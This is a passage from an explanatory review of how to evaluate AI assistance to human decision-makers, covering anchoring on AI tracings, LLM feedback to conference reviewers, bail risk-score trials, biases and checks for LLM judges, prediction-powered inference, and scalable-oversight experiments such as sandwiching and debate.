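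The other way to reply to this objection is to compare the cardiologists' final readings with the independent readings that the scans had received in ordinary care. If the cardiologists had let poor software tracings through, their final readings should have been further from the earlier ones when the software traced first than when a sonographer did. They were closer, with an average difference of 6.29 points when the software traced first and 7.23 when a sonographer did. The interval for the gap between the two groups runs from about 0.5 to 1.3 points.

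The old reading has errors of its own, but it can still show which group was more accurate if those errors average out to zero and are unrelated to the errors in the final readings. In that case:

average squared difference = average squared error of final reading + average squared error of old reading

Suppose the final readings have an average squared error of 30 in one group and 40 in the other, and the old readings have an average squared error of 40. The average squared differences between the final and old readings are then 70 and 80. The old readings add the same 40 to both because the scans were assigned to groups at random, so the more accurate group still has the smaller difference.

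This reasoning fails if the software and the old readings share a mistake. For example, if both tend to draw the chamber slightly too large, the software will look more accurate than it is. Training it at a different hospital makes this less likely, but cardiologists at both hospitals may have the same habits.

### Staying close to the first number

In both groups, the final reading was much closer to the first tracing than to the old reading. When the software traced first, the final reading differed by an average of 2.79 points from the first tracing and 6.29 points from the old reading. When a sonographer traced first, the average differences were 3.77 and 7.23 points. He and colleagues see this as evidence of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number seen.

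Anchoring may be only part of the explanation, because the cardiologists started from a tracing of one heartbeat and whoever made the old reading may have measured a different one. A third group of cardiologists who traced the heart from scratch would have helped separate the two explanations.

Researchers could also measure anchoring directly by deliberately shifting some of the first tracings. If raising the first figure by 10 points raises the final one by 6, cardiologists are removing only 40% of the added error. Using stored scans would put no patient at risk.

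People can also anchor on their own estimates. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* gives this as one reason people use too little of the advice they receive. The same AI may therefore have more influence when it supplies the first draft than when it comments on a decision already made, so researchers shouldn't compare rates of change between the two designs.

Anchoring is especially troublesome when several answers are plausible, because a reader can accept a suggestion without making an obvious mistake. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 people to label the themes in quotes from community discussions. Some saw labels suggested by a language model, while others worked alone. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster. People often adopted them, which significantly changed the labels the quotes received.

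Schroeder and colleagues then used the labels to test language models, which scored significantly higher against the assisted labels than against the unassisted ones. The scores were higher because the people who made the assisted labels had moved towards the models' answers, not because the models had improved.

### Feedback to peer reviewers

Peer reviews are another kind of work with no correct answer. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of an assistant at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the assistant could send private suggestions. It asked reviewers to make vague criticisms more specific, pointed them to passages that might answer their questions and flagged unprofessional remarks. Reviewers could ignore the suggestions, which played no part in the decisions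 on papers.

The researchers randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews for feedback. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received it, compared with 9.4% of the control group. The 26.6% figure leaves out selected reviews that received no feedback, mostly because the assistant had found nothing to improve. If these are included, reviewers revised at least 22.4% of the selected reviews, still more than twice the control group's rate.

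The control group received no message, so some of this increase may have come from the reminder rather than the advice. Sending that group a neutral note asking reviewers to reread their work would have shown how much.

The revisions also varied in what they achieved. One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. When the assistant pointed out that the paper seemed to report results for Llama 2, the reviewer asked instead about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. Thakkar and colleagues give this as an example of a reviewer using the feedback. The new question is more precise, but answering it would require more work from the authors, and the change alone doesn't show whether that work would improve the paper.

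To judge quality, two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and they preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But the 100 were chosen from reviews that had received three or four suggestions and whose reviewers had adopted more than 60% of them, while most reviewers who received feedback changed nothing. In *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, a summary on the conference's blog, Zou and Thakkar leave out how the 100 were chosen and write that the feedback improved quality "in 89% of the cases".

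The revised reviews may have been preferred partly because they were longer, since reviewers who revised after feedback added 80 words on average. In the *Peer reviews of peer reviews* trial, useless padding raised reviews' scores by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale, but it nearly tripled their length, so an extra 80 words is unlikely to explain the whole preference. A better test would have included reviews that people in the control group revised without AI, to show whether the assistant led to better revisions or only to more of them.

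The later effects were small. Authors' replies were 6% longer when the review had been selected for feedback, which the researchers interpret as greater engagement. It is hard to attribute this to better reviews alone, because authors also wrote longer replies to reviews that were left unchanged after feedback, averaging 840 words compared with 807 in the control group. However, the unchanged reviews may have differed from the control group's to begin with, since reviewers chose which reviews to revise.

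The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of papers with none, a difference that was not statistically significant. Given the number of papers, the data are consistent with anything from almost no difference to an increase of about 3 percentage points. The feedback could also have changed which papers were accepted without much changing the acceptance rate.

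Even a clear rise in acceptances would not have shown that the decisions were better. Thakkar and colleagues mention an experiment at another conference in 2014, in which two independent committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of papers. Repeating that experiment with and without AI feedback could show whether the feedback makes decisions more consistent, though two committees could agree on a wrong decision.

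### What else do researchers need to measure?

An independent expert can compare the decisions someone made before and after seeing the AI's advice, without knowing what the AI advised or which decision came first. The expert only needs to judge the decisions that changed, so if an assistant changed 50 of 1,000 treatment plans, the expert reads 50 pairs of plans instead of 1,000. The set should also include plans that doctors revised without AI, to account for the effect of reviewing a plan a second time.

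Researchers can also wait for the outcome and compare all the patients in the two randomised groups. Comparing patients whose doctors changed their plans with patients whose doctors did not could mislead, because doctors choose when to change a plan. At ICLR, for example, reviewers who submitted early were more likely to revise, and they may have been more diligent to begin with. Comparing the whole groups avoids this problem, but the average effect is smaller because it includes patients whose plans did not change. If a changed plan raises a patient's chance of recovery by 20 percentage points and the AI changes 10% of plans, recovery in the whole group rises by only 2 points. Detecting an effect one-tenth as large takes about 100 times as many patients.

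Finally, some mistakes are worse than others. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) proposes judging advice by the expected loss from the final decisions, which takes into account how serious each error is. Suppose an AI changes the plans of 30 patients with a suspicious lump, and later tests show who had cancer. Under this approach, the changes would be judged by how much harm the wrong plans could cause as well as by how many plans were wrong.

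| Change in plan | Had cancer | Did not have cancer |
|---|---|---|
| From waiting to biopsy | 4 | 16 |
| From biopsy to waiting | 1 | 9 |

Only 13 of the 30 changes were right: the four biopsies that found cancer and the nine unnecessary biopsies that patients avoided. Overall, the changes led to three fewer missed cancers and seven more unnecessary biopsies. Although most of the changes were wrong, together they were worthwhile if missing a cancer is more than 7/3, or about 2.3, times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Doctors and patients may never agree on the exact ratio, but they only need to agree on whether it is above 2.3.

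## What if the decision hides the outcome that would judge it?

The biopsy table relied on later tests to show which patients had cancer. Without those tests, a doctor who decides against a biopsy may not learn for years whether the patient had cancer. If researchers counted only the cancers that biopsies confirmed, they would leave out the ones doctors missed, and the doctors would look better at spotting cancer than they are.

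The selective labels problem in bail decisions is worse, because no later test can reveal what a jailed person would have done if released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the problem is also common outside criminal justice.

One response is to use the outcomes of released people to estimate the missing outcomes of jailed people with similar records. But judges know things that the records leave out. In the Dane County trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and defence lawyers sometimes described the person's job and family. If two people have the same record and the judge jails the one with the more alarming police report, the released person's behaviour is a poor guide to what the jailed person would have done. *Algorithmic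 Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) warns that estimates that ignore such information may be badly biased. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) adds that every method of filling in the outcomes relies on assumptions nobody can verify, and that models behave differently depending on the method.

### What random allocation reveals

Ben-Michael and colleagues found a way to compare assisted and unassisted decisions without estimating any individual's missing outcome. Researchers show the AI's advice in randomly chosen cases, and a human makes every decision. A release counts as wrong if the person reoffends. A detention counts as correct if the person would have reoffended after release, and needless otherwise.

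Suppose each group has 1,000 people. Without AI, the judge releases 600, of whom 120 reoffend. With AI, the judge releases 560, of whom 100 reoffend. Let R be the number in each group who would reoffend if the judge released everyone. Nobody knows R, but random allocation makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance. Everyone who would reoffend is either wrongly released or correctly detained, so those two numbers add up to R. Everyone else is either correctly released or needlessly detained, so those two add up to 1,000 − R.

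| | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly released | 120 | 100 | −20 |
| Correctly released | 480 | 460 | −20 |
| Correctly detained | R − 120 | R − 100 | +20 |
| Needlessly detained | 520 − R | 540 − R | +20 |

R disappears from the last column, so the AI leads to 20 more correct detentions and 20 more needless ones whatever R is. We still don't know how many mistakes the unassisted judge makes. R could be anywhere from 120 to 520, so the number of mistakes could also be anywhere from 120 to 520. But the AI doesn't change that number, because it removes 20 wrong releases and adds 20 needless detentions.

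The same reasoning applies to biopsies. If doctors with AI find 10 more cancers than doctors without it find in an equally large group of patients, they must have missed about 10 fewer.

Chance will leave the two groups slightly different, so a real study needs a confidence interval. With 1,000 people in each group, the interval for the change in the error rate would extend about 6 percentage points either side of zero.

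As with the changed biopsy plans, whether the AI helps depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a needless detention is w times as bad as a wrong release, the AI changes the total harm by −20 + 20w. The judge therefore does better with the AI if w is below 1 and better without it if w is above 1. For example, the change in harm is −10 if w is 0.5 and +20 if w is 2.

### Why the AI alone is harder to judge

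This design has no group in which the AI makes the decisions, but researchers can still work out what it would have decided in each case and compare that with the judge's decision. The two make the same mistakes wherever they agree, so any difference in their error rates comes from the cases where they disagree.

Suppose that, in the unassisted group, the AI would have detained 200 of the 600 people the judge released. The outcomes of these 200 are known, and 50 of them reoffended. Detaining them all would have avoided 50 wrong releases and added 150 needless detentions, a net increase of 100 mistakes.

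Suppose the AI would also have released 90 of the 400 people the judge detained. Nobody knows how many of these 90 would have reoffended. Releasing them would avoid 90 mistakes if none reoffended and add 90 if all did. Following the AI would therefore have led to between 10 and 190 more mistakes than the judge made. The range is wide, but the judge makes fewer mistakes even under the assumption most favourable to the AI.

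The conclusion again depends on the weights. If a needless detention is only half as bad as a wrong release, the range runs from −20 to 115, and we can't tell from the data which is better. Data from the assisted group can sometimes narrow the range, because the judge may have released more people in that group whom the AI also rated as safe.

### The trial in Dane County

The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score that a fixed formula calculates from a person's age and criminal history. The PSA rates the risk of missing court and of new criminal activity from 1 to 6, and flags a high risk of violence. A set of local rules, the Decision Making Framework (DMF), turns these ratings into a recommendation. Imai and colleagues describe how a clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and the judge received the score only if the number was even. Prosecutors could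 not see the next number, so they could not steer a case into a particular group.

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed the first hearings of 1,891 people, about 40% of the cases in the trial. They compared signature bonds, which let people go without paying, with cash bail. Some people given cash bail paid and went free, and some given signature bonds stayed in jail because immigration or other authorities asked the jail to hold them, so cash bail is not the same as detention. A "needless" decision in this trial therefore means requiring cash bail from someone who would not have reoffended on a signature bond.

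The score had some influence on the judge, who went against its recommendation in 30% of cases without seeing it and in 24% after seeing it. But Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in wrong releases, needless bail or total mistakes.

Imai and colleagues published counts from a slightly earlier version of the data, which are enough for a rough check. The judge gave signature bonds to 705 of 943 people without the score and 705 of 948 with it. New criminal activity followed 211 of the bonds given without the score and 202 of those given with it. By the reasoning above, the score reduced wrong releases by 1.07 percentage points and needless bail by 0.67, so mistakes fell by 1.74 points. A simple 95% interval runs from about 9 points fewer mistakes to 5.5 points more. The full analysis also adjusts for people's records, which can make it more precise, but this calculation suggests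 that the earlier data could not rule out either a useful benefit or a real harm.

The score alone was harsher than the judge. In the unassisted group, it recommended cash bail for 195 people who got signature bonds from the judge, and signature bonds for only 89 people who got cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that following the score would have significantly increased needless bail. Its overall performance depends on how the two kinds of error are weighted and which outcome is measured. The table shows how bad needless bail must be, compared with a wrong release, before the data clearly favour the judge. The first figure comes from the published paper and the other two from a 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues.

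| Outcome to prevent | The judge is clearly better if needless bail is at least |
|---|---|
| New criminal activity | 1.78 times as bad |
| Missed court date | 1.63 times as bad |
| New violent criminal activity | 0.35 times as bad |

If both mistakes are equally bad, the judge is clearly better than the score only when the outcome measured is violent crime. Few people in the trial went on to commit violent crime, so most of the extra bail would have been needless by that measure. The score did not clearly beat the judge at any relative weight of the two mistakes from 0.01 to 100.

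Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the facts behind the score to Llama 3, a language model, and asked it to decide each case as a Dane County judge would. Llama 3 too would have imposed far more needless bail than the judge. The model did not have the police report or the lawyers' comments, and newer models might do better, so this result mainly shows that researchers can use an old trial to test an AI that was never part of it.

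### When a correct decision achieves nothing

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the full trial, which enrolled people from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The score's influence on decisions was clearer with more cases. Among people rated 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, 45% received a signature bond when the score was available and 58% when it was not. But new criminal activity followed in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it, and missed court dates and days in jail did not differ significantly.

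One tentative explanation from Danser and colleagues is that the score did not separate risky people from safe ones very well. People with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores. Another, also tentative, is that bail itself prevented little misconduct. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail.

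The second explanation exposes a limit of the method. Ben-Michael and colleagues call cash bail correct if the person would have reoffended on a signature bond, even if they would also have reoffended after paying. Suppose an AI leads to 20 more correct bail decisions, but bail stops only four of those people from reoffending. The method would still count 20 fewer wrong releases. Comparing total reoffending in the two groups, as Danser and colleagues did, avoids this problem. But that comparison leaves out the cost to people who needlessly had to find the money, so a study should report both.

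### Did the score work only through the decision?

The calculation assumes that the AI's advice can change what people do only by changing the judge's decision. Suppose the judge releases the same 600 people with or without the AI, but the AI's warnings lead to closer supervision, and 100 reoffend instead of 120. The method would count 20 fewer wrong releases and 20 fewer needless detentions, for a total of 40 prevented mistakes, even though no decision about release had changed.

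Imai and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable in Dane County, because defendants would probably not know or care whether the judge had seen a score. But they acknowledge that the score could have influenced conditions of release, such as monitoring, which their analysis ignored. The recommendation also covered supervision. Danser and colleagues report that the prosecution and defence lawyers could see the score too. A defence lawyer who saw that a client was at high risk of missing court might have taken extra care to remind them. MDRC (2023), a research organisation, says that pretrial caseworkers had scores for all assessed cases from January 2020, after the trial ended, which suggests that they may have had scores for some cases during it. Researchers can reduce the risk by keeping the advice from anyone who deals with the person after the hearing, and by treating supervision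 as part of the decision.

The method also assumes that advice in one case does not affect another. As in a crossover study, a judge may apply what they learned from the scores to cases without one, which would make the AI's effect seem smaller. Imai and colleagues used only each person's first hearing, so a score could not influence that person's later hearings, and they report evidence that supports the assumption. Gradual learning by the judge would be harder to detect. Allocating judges instead of cases would keep this learning from affecting cases without scores, but would require many more judges.

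### Arrests are not the same as crimes

According to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*, the score estimates the likelihood of "a new arrest". Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime because police never find out about some crimes and sometimes arrest the wrong person. These errors can change the result of the comparison even when they are equally common in both groups. The table applies two kinds of error to the invented example, in which 120 and 100 released people appeared to reoffend.

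| How arrests relate to crimes | Extra correct detentions with AI | Extra needless detentions with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests match crimes exactly | 20 | 20 |
| Police arrest only half of those who reoffend | 40 | 0 |
| A quarter of those arrested are innocent | 15 | 25 |

In the second row, 240 people really reoffended without AI and 200 with it, which leaves 360 correct releases in each group. All 40 extra detentions were therefore correct. The AI looks much better here than in the first row, but it looks worse in the last row.

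Unequal policing can also make a score based on criminal records seem better at predicting crime than it is. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will tend to have longer records and will also be more likely to be rearrested for the same behaviour. The AI in the knee X-ray study similarly received credit for repeating mistakes in the labels it had learned from. Missed court dates are a more reliable measure than rearrests because the court can see who is absent. For crime, researchers can repeat the calculation with different assumptions about unrecorded offences and mistaken arrests, and report which assumptions would reverse the result.

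## Can a language model do the scoring?

When researchers can't observe outcomes, they often have to rely on expert ratings, which are slow and expensive to collect. An LLM judge is a large language model that scores work, usually with a rubric, and it can score far more work than experts can. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026) had four models mark 122 patient summaries written by medical students. A model could mark all the summaries on six criteria, five times over, in one to two hours.

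Models can also be very consistent. Claude Sonnet 4 gave almost identical scores in all five runs (intraclass correlation at least 0.99). But it matched the experts' scores only 71% of the time, even with the best of four prompts. Agreement was higher on simple questions, such as whether the summary identified the patient, than on how well the student had narrowed down the diagnosis.

### When more than one rating is reasonable

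Researchers usually check a model judge by comparing its scores with human ones, but people may disagree with each other for good reasons. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a judge classified how chatbots responded when users contradicted them. On whether the chatbot had stood by its claim, agreement (kappa) was 0.52 between the judge and a human expert, and 0.54 between two human experts. The judge's agreement with the expert looks poor by itself, but it was almost as high as the agreement between the two experts.

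*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that agreement with experts can lead researchers to choose the wrong judge. Suppose experts say whether each of 100 treatment plans is safe to use. The answer is clear for 60 plans, but "yes" and "no" are both reasonable for the other 40. The experts have to choose one answer, so they cautiously say "no" to all 40. Judge A also says "no" to these, and judge B says "yes".

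| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 60 clear plans | 50 | 60 |
| Same answer as the experts on the other 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Agreement with the experts | 90% | 60% |
| Share of answers that are reasonable | 90% | 100% |

Judge A has the higher agreement score even though it makes ten mistakes and judge B makes none. If the experts could select every answer they considered reasonable, judge B would score higher.

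Guerdan and colleagues found, using real ratings, that the usual agreement measure can select a poor judge. They tested five models as judges of whether online comments were toxic. The human raters' answers did not separate "not toxic" from "hard to say", so the researchers had to assume what share of people who gave this combined answer would also have accepted "toxic". The usual measure selected Claude 3.5 Sonnet whatever they assumed. If 20% would have accepted "toxic", Sonnet was the best choice and matched people's decisions about which comments to block 68% of the time. If 30% would have, Sonnet matched only 55% of the decisions, while another model matched 84%.

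It therefore helps to let raters choose "either" and to collect several ratings of each item. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, collecting three ratings instead of one improved the choice of judge more than any other change they tried. The choice of raters matters too. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares judges separately with different groups of human raters and reports that the groups disagree a great deal about individual items.

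A judge can also agree with people because both favor well-presented answers. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, used surface features alone to predict the preferred answer in five public data sets. Their predictions matched 55% to 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a set often used to test judges. A judge could therefore do better than chance on these data sets without assessing the substance of any answer.

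### Their own writing, or AI writing in general?

A language-model judge that favours AI-written text will overstate the benefit of AI assistance. *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications* (Hao, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) compared language-model judges with clinicians on replies to 157 messages from prostate cancer patients. The clinic's staff had answered each message, and a bot based on GPT-4 then wrote its own reply. Three clinicians scored the replies without knowing who had written them. They rated the staff's replies higher for completeness, correctness and clarity, and the bot's higher for empathy.

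Four models then scored the same replies with the same rubric. According to the paper's text, they all favoured the bot on all four criteria. The table shows the average total scores, out of 20, for three of them.

| Judge | Bot's replies | Staff's replies | Bot's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.70 | 15.83 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.05 | 13.14 | 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 | 15.50 | 13.57 | 1.93 |

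The fourth judge was GPT-4, the model behind the bot. According to the paper's text, GPT-4 favoured the bot, but a figure caption lists scores of 19.45 for the staff and 17.7 for the bot. If the caption's numbers are swapped, the bot led by 1.75.

Hao and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 recognised and favoured its own writing. If so, it should have given the bot a larger lead than Gemini and Llama did, since those models come from other companies. Its lead was at least slightly smaller than theirs, which suggests a general preference for AI-written replies.

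The study can't show whether style caused this preference. Length probably didn't, since the bot's replies averaged 135 words and the staff's 132. The judges may instead have missed medical mistakes that the clinicians noticed. To separate the two explanations, researchers could rewrite the staff's replies in the bot's style without changing the advice and see whether the judges' scores rise.

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found that judges favour their own output, and a later one that linked this to how familiar the text is to the model. Judges might therefore also favour the writing of similar models, which may be familiar to them too. The paper's own study, of an AI coach for dental hygiene students, found no clear sign that judges favoured models from their own family, although it could have missed a small effect.

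Choosing a judge from a different company is therefore sensible, but it may not be enough. Unlike unassisted work, assisted work often contains AI-written text, so any judge that scores such text higher will favour the assisted group.

### Screening a judge without reference answers

Researchers can rule out some judges before asking experts for help, for example by running each judge twice on the same work to see whether its verdicts change. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges each changed about 14% of their verdicts on which of two answers was better, though their verdicts on many of the 29 questions never changed. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), at least one in five scores differed from the judge's most frequent score for the same answer. Both studies let the models' output vary at random, while Stadler and colleagues reduced this variation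 as far as possible. Reducing it makes a judge more repeatable but doesn't correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

Researchers can also test a judge by swapping the order of the two answers, which should not change its verdict. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested eight judges this way and found that their verdicts were inconsistent 31.4% of the time on average, and 24.4% for the best judge. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a judge based on a Mistral model chose the better answer 96.7% of the time when it came first and 26.5% when it came second. With the order randomised, the judge would be right about 62% of the time. Researchers can run every comparison in both orders and treat conflicting verdicts as ties.

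Scoring each answer separately avoids the problem of order, but judges tend to give generous scores when they have nothing to compare an answer with. In the dental study, two of the five judges gave full marks for correctness and completeness to more than 80% of answers, which makes it hard to show that one set of answers is better than another.

A third check is to deliberately damage an answer and see whether its score falls. A judge that gave every answer 4 out of 5 would pass the first two checks but fail this one. Chen and colleagues made small edits to scientific claims and had human annotators identify which edits changed whether the evidence supported the claim. Seven judges kept the same verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the meaningful ones.

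The judges were better at detecting claims that had been broadened to more cases than claims that had been made more certain. For example, they were more likely to detect a change from "may improve performance in this basin" to "improves performance in all basins" than a change to "substantially and consistently improves performance". These judges would often miss it if an assistant made doctors' notes sound more certain than the evidence allowed.

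### What the dental study could and couldn't find out

DeShong and colleagues used different checks. They trained two small models to coach students, using practice scenarios and feedback that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote and no expert had checked. Five judge models then scored 1,200 answers on seven measures. Two were commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and three were smaller models that a college could run on its own computers.

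The researchers first looked for unusable scores. One of the three smaller judges failed to score 1.6% of the items, and another gave off-scale values for 8%. They then compared the smaller judges with the two commercial ones. Two of the smaller judges passed because they agreed with the commercial judges about as well as those judges agreed with each other on six of the seven measures. This standard was not very demanding, since the commercial judges' scores correlated with each other at 0.34 to 0.58.

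DeShong and colleagues used 35 answers that had gone wrong by accident, rather than damaging answers on purpose. Nearly all of them contained the feedback followed by repetitive, irrelevant or invented text, which continued until the model reached its length limit. The average score Claude gave for following instructions fell from 0.96 on normal answers to 0.27 on these. Granite, one of the smaller judges, clearly failed by rating the faulty answers almost as relevant as the normal ones, 0.98 against 0.99. GPT-6.1 Sol scored the faulty answers slightly higher for completeness than the normal ones. The researchers also consider this a failure, but that is less clear because the feedback may have been complete before the rambling began. Researchers who damage answers should decide beforehand which scores ought to fall.

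Passing these checks makes a judge usable, but it doesn't show that its scores are right. GPT-6.1 Sol reported invented claims in 121 of the 400 answers from the fully trained coaches. In 39 of those cases, none of the other four judges agreed. GPT-6.1 Sol may have flagged claims that weren't invented, or it may have caught mistakes that the others missed. A check based on similarity to the other judges would count against it either way, and their agreement with each other is weak evidence if they share errors, as Kohli's nine models did. No dental hygiene expert has graded the answers yet, so the study can't show which judges were right.

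### Can experts apply the standard themselves?

Before asking a model to copy experts, researchers should find out whether the experts can apply their own standard consistently. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI, where all of its authors work, does this for AI answers about the news. Senior experts write the standards, and two other experts apply them separately. Their agreement must reach at least 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. If it is lower, senior experts look at the disagreements and rewrite the unclear parts of the standards.

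The researchers build a judge only after this step, and it needs an F1 score above 0.70 against the experts' final labels. The table shows the results on new examples.

| What was judged | Agreement between experts (95% interval) | Judge's F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source cited | 0.83 (0.76 to 0.89) | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 (0.52 to 0.83) | 0.97 |
| Whether the answer is neutral | 0.72 (0.60 to 0.83) | 0.86 |
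| Direction of any political lean | 0.65 (0.51 to 0.78) | 0.79 |

Political lean fell just short of the requirement, but Goldfarb and colleagues kept it and are still improving the instructions. Only the first standard clearly passed, because the intervals for the second and third extend well below 0.67.

The finished judge agreed closely with the experts on which sources were poor (kappa 0.79). Two AI systems that had to write their own rubrics agreed with them far less (0.30 and 0.03). But those systems worked without the experts' definition of a poor source, so the gap mainly shows that a judge needs the experts' criteria. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that expert consensus is not objective truth, and that another equally qualified panel might have set a different standard. They also reduce each disagreement to a single label, which can hide cases where several ratings are reasonable.

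### Correcting the judge with a small human sample

If a judge is useful but biased, researchers can have people score a random sample of the work and use the difference to correct the judge's result. This is called prediction-powered inference:

corrected average = judge's average on all items + average of (human score − judge's score) on the sample

Suppose a study has 2,000 pairs of treatment plans, each with one assisted and one unassisted plan for the same patient. The judge scores the assisted plans 0.60 points higher on average. People then score a random 200 of the pairs and find an average gain of 0.35, while the judge's scores for those 200 show a gain of 0.62. The judge overstates the gain by 0.27 on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 2,000 pairs is 0.60 − 0.27 = 0.33.

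The human scores already gave an estimate of 0.35, so the purpose of adding the judge is to make that estimate more precise. Suppose the gain has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across pairs, whether people or the judge do the scoring. How much the judge helps then depends on how closely its scores follow the human scores across pairs.

| Method | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 2,000 pairs | 0.60 | 0.53 to 0.67 |
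| People alone, 200 pairs | 0.35 | 0.14 to 0.56 |
| Corrected, correlation of 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.19 to 0.47 |
| Corrected, correlation of 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.09 to 0.57 |

Using the judge alone gives the narrowest interval, but it is centred on the wrong number. With a correlation of 0.8, the corrected estimate is as precise as if people had scored about 435 pairs. With a correlation of 0.3, it is less precise than an estimate from the human scores alone. In this example, the judge improves precision only if the correlation is above 0.5. The intervals are calculated as if the pairs were independent, so they would be too narrow if a few doctors had written all the plans.

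The sample has to be random. If people scored only the pairs that were difficult for the judge, the correction would reflect the judge's errors on those pairs and might be wrong for the rest.

The method corrects the judge's scores towards those of the people who scored the sample, so it also reproduces their mistakes. If they gave the assisted plans an extra 0.20 points for polished writing, the true gain would be about 0.13, but the corrected estimate would still be 0.33. Guerdan and colleagues raise the same concern about treating a single human rating as correct. Since people need to score only 200 pairs instead of 2,000, researchers can have several experts score each pair, with more time and better blinding.

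## Can a method be tested first where the answer is known?

Researchers can first test the assistance on tasks whose answers they know but the participants don't, which avoids relying on experts who may share a mistake. If the AI helps people there, researchers can argue that it will also help with tasks that have no answer key, but they need separate evidence for that.

### An AI that knows more than its users

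AI safety researchers want to know how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, a problem they call scalable oversight. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed "sandwiching", which tests supervision methods on tasks that an AI does better than non-experts but worse than experts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes how non-experts supervise the AI using the method under test, and how researchers measure how far the result falls short of what experts would have achieved.

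Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2022. People who could talk to a language model answered difficult multiple-choice questions better than either people or the model did alone. This suggested that people could tell the model's good advice from its bad. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* (2025) and found that people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer factual questions correctly. They suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest.

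That strategy can beat both the person alone and the AI alone. Suppose each question has two options, and a person knows the answer to 40% of the questions and guesses the rest, for a score of 70%. The AI is right 75% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person copies the AI only when they don't know the answer, they score 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 85% without judging any arguments. If they know none of the answers, they score 75%, the same as the AI.

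Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few participants would know, on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The 192 participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after questioning a model that was right 75% of the time. They gained 16 percentage points but would have done better by copying the model every time, which a study without an AI-alone score would have missed. Before questioning the model, half of the participants read its arguments for both options. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, although an unplanned analysis found that it helped on questions the model got wrong.

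In a second experiment, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answer to each of 48 questions and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Ten people who worked without AI also averaged 73%, and two of them beat all 106 freelancers, though these ten were not randomly assigned. The freelancers' research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. If the questions had had no known answers, evaluators could have mistaken this added confidence for a benefit.

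### Two AIs argue and a person decides

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, hoping that lies would be harder to defend than to expose. Researchers often compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that is right only half the time.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and chose participants so that about half started with a false belief about the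 topic. The table shows how often people were right before and after they heard the AI's arguments.

| Study | Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 study, debate led consultancy by 15 points among people with mainstream views. Its lead of 5 points among sceptics could be due to chance.

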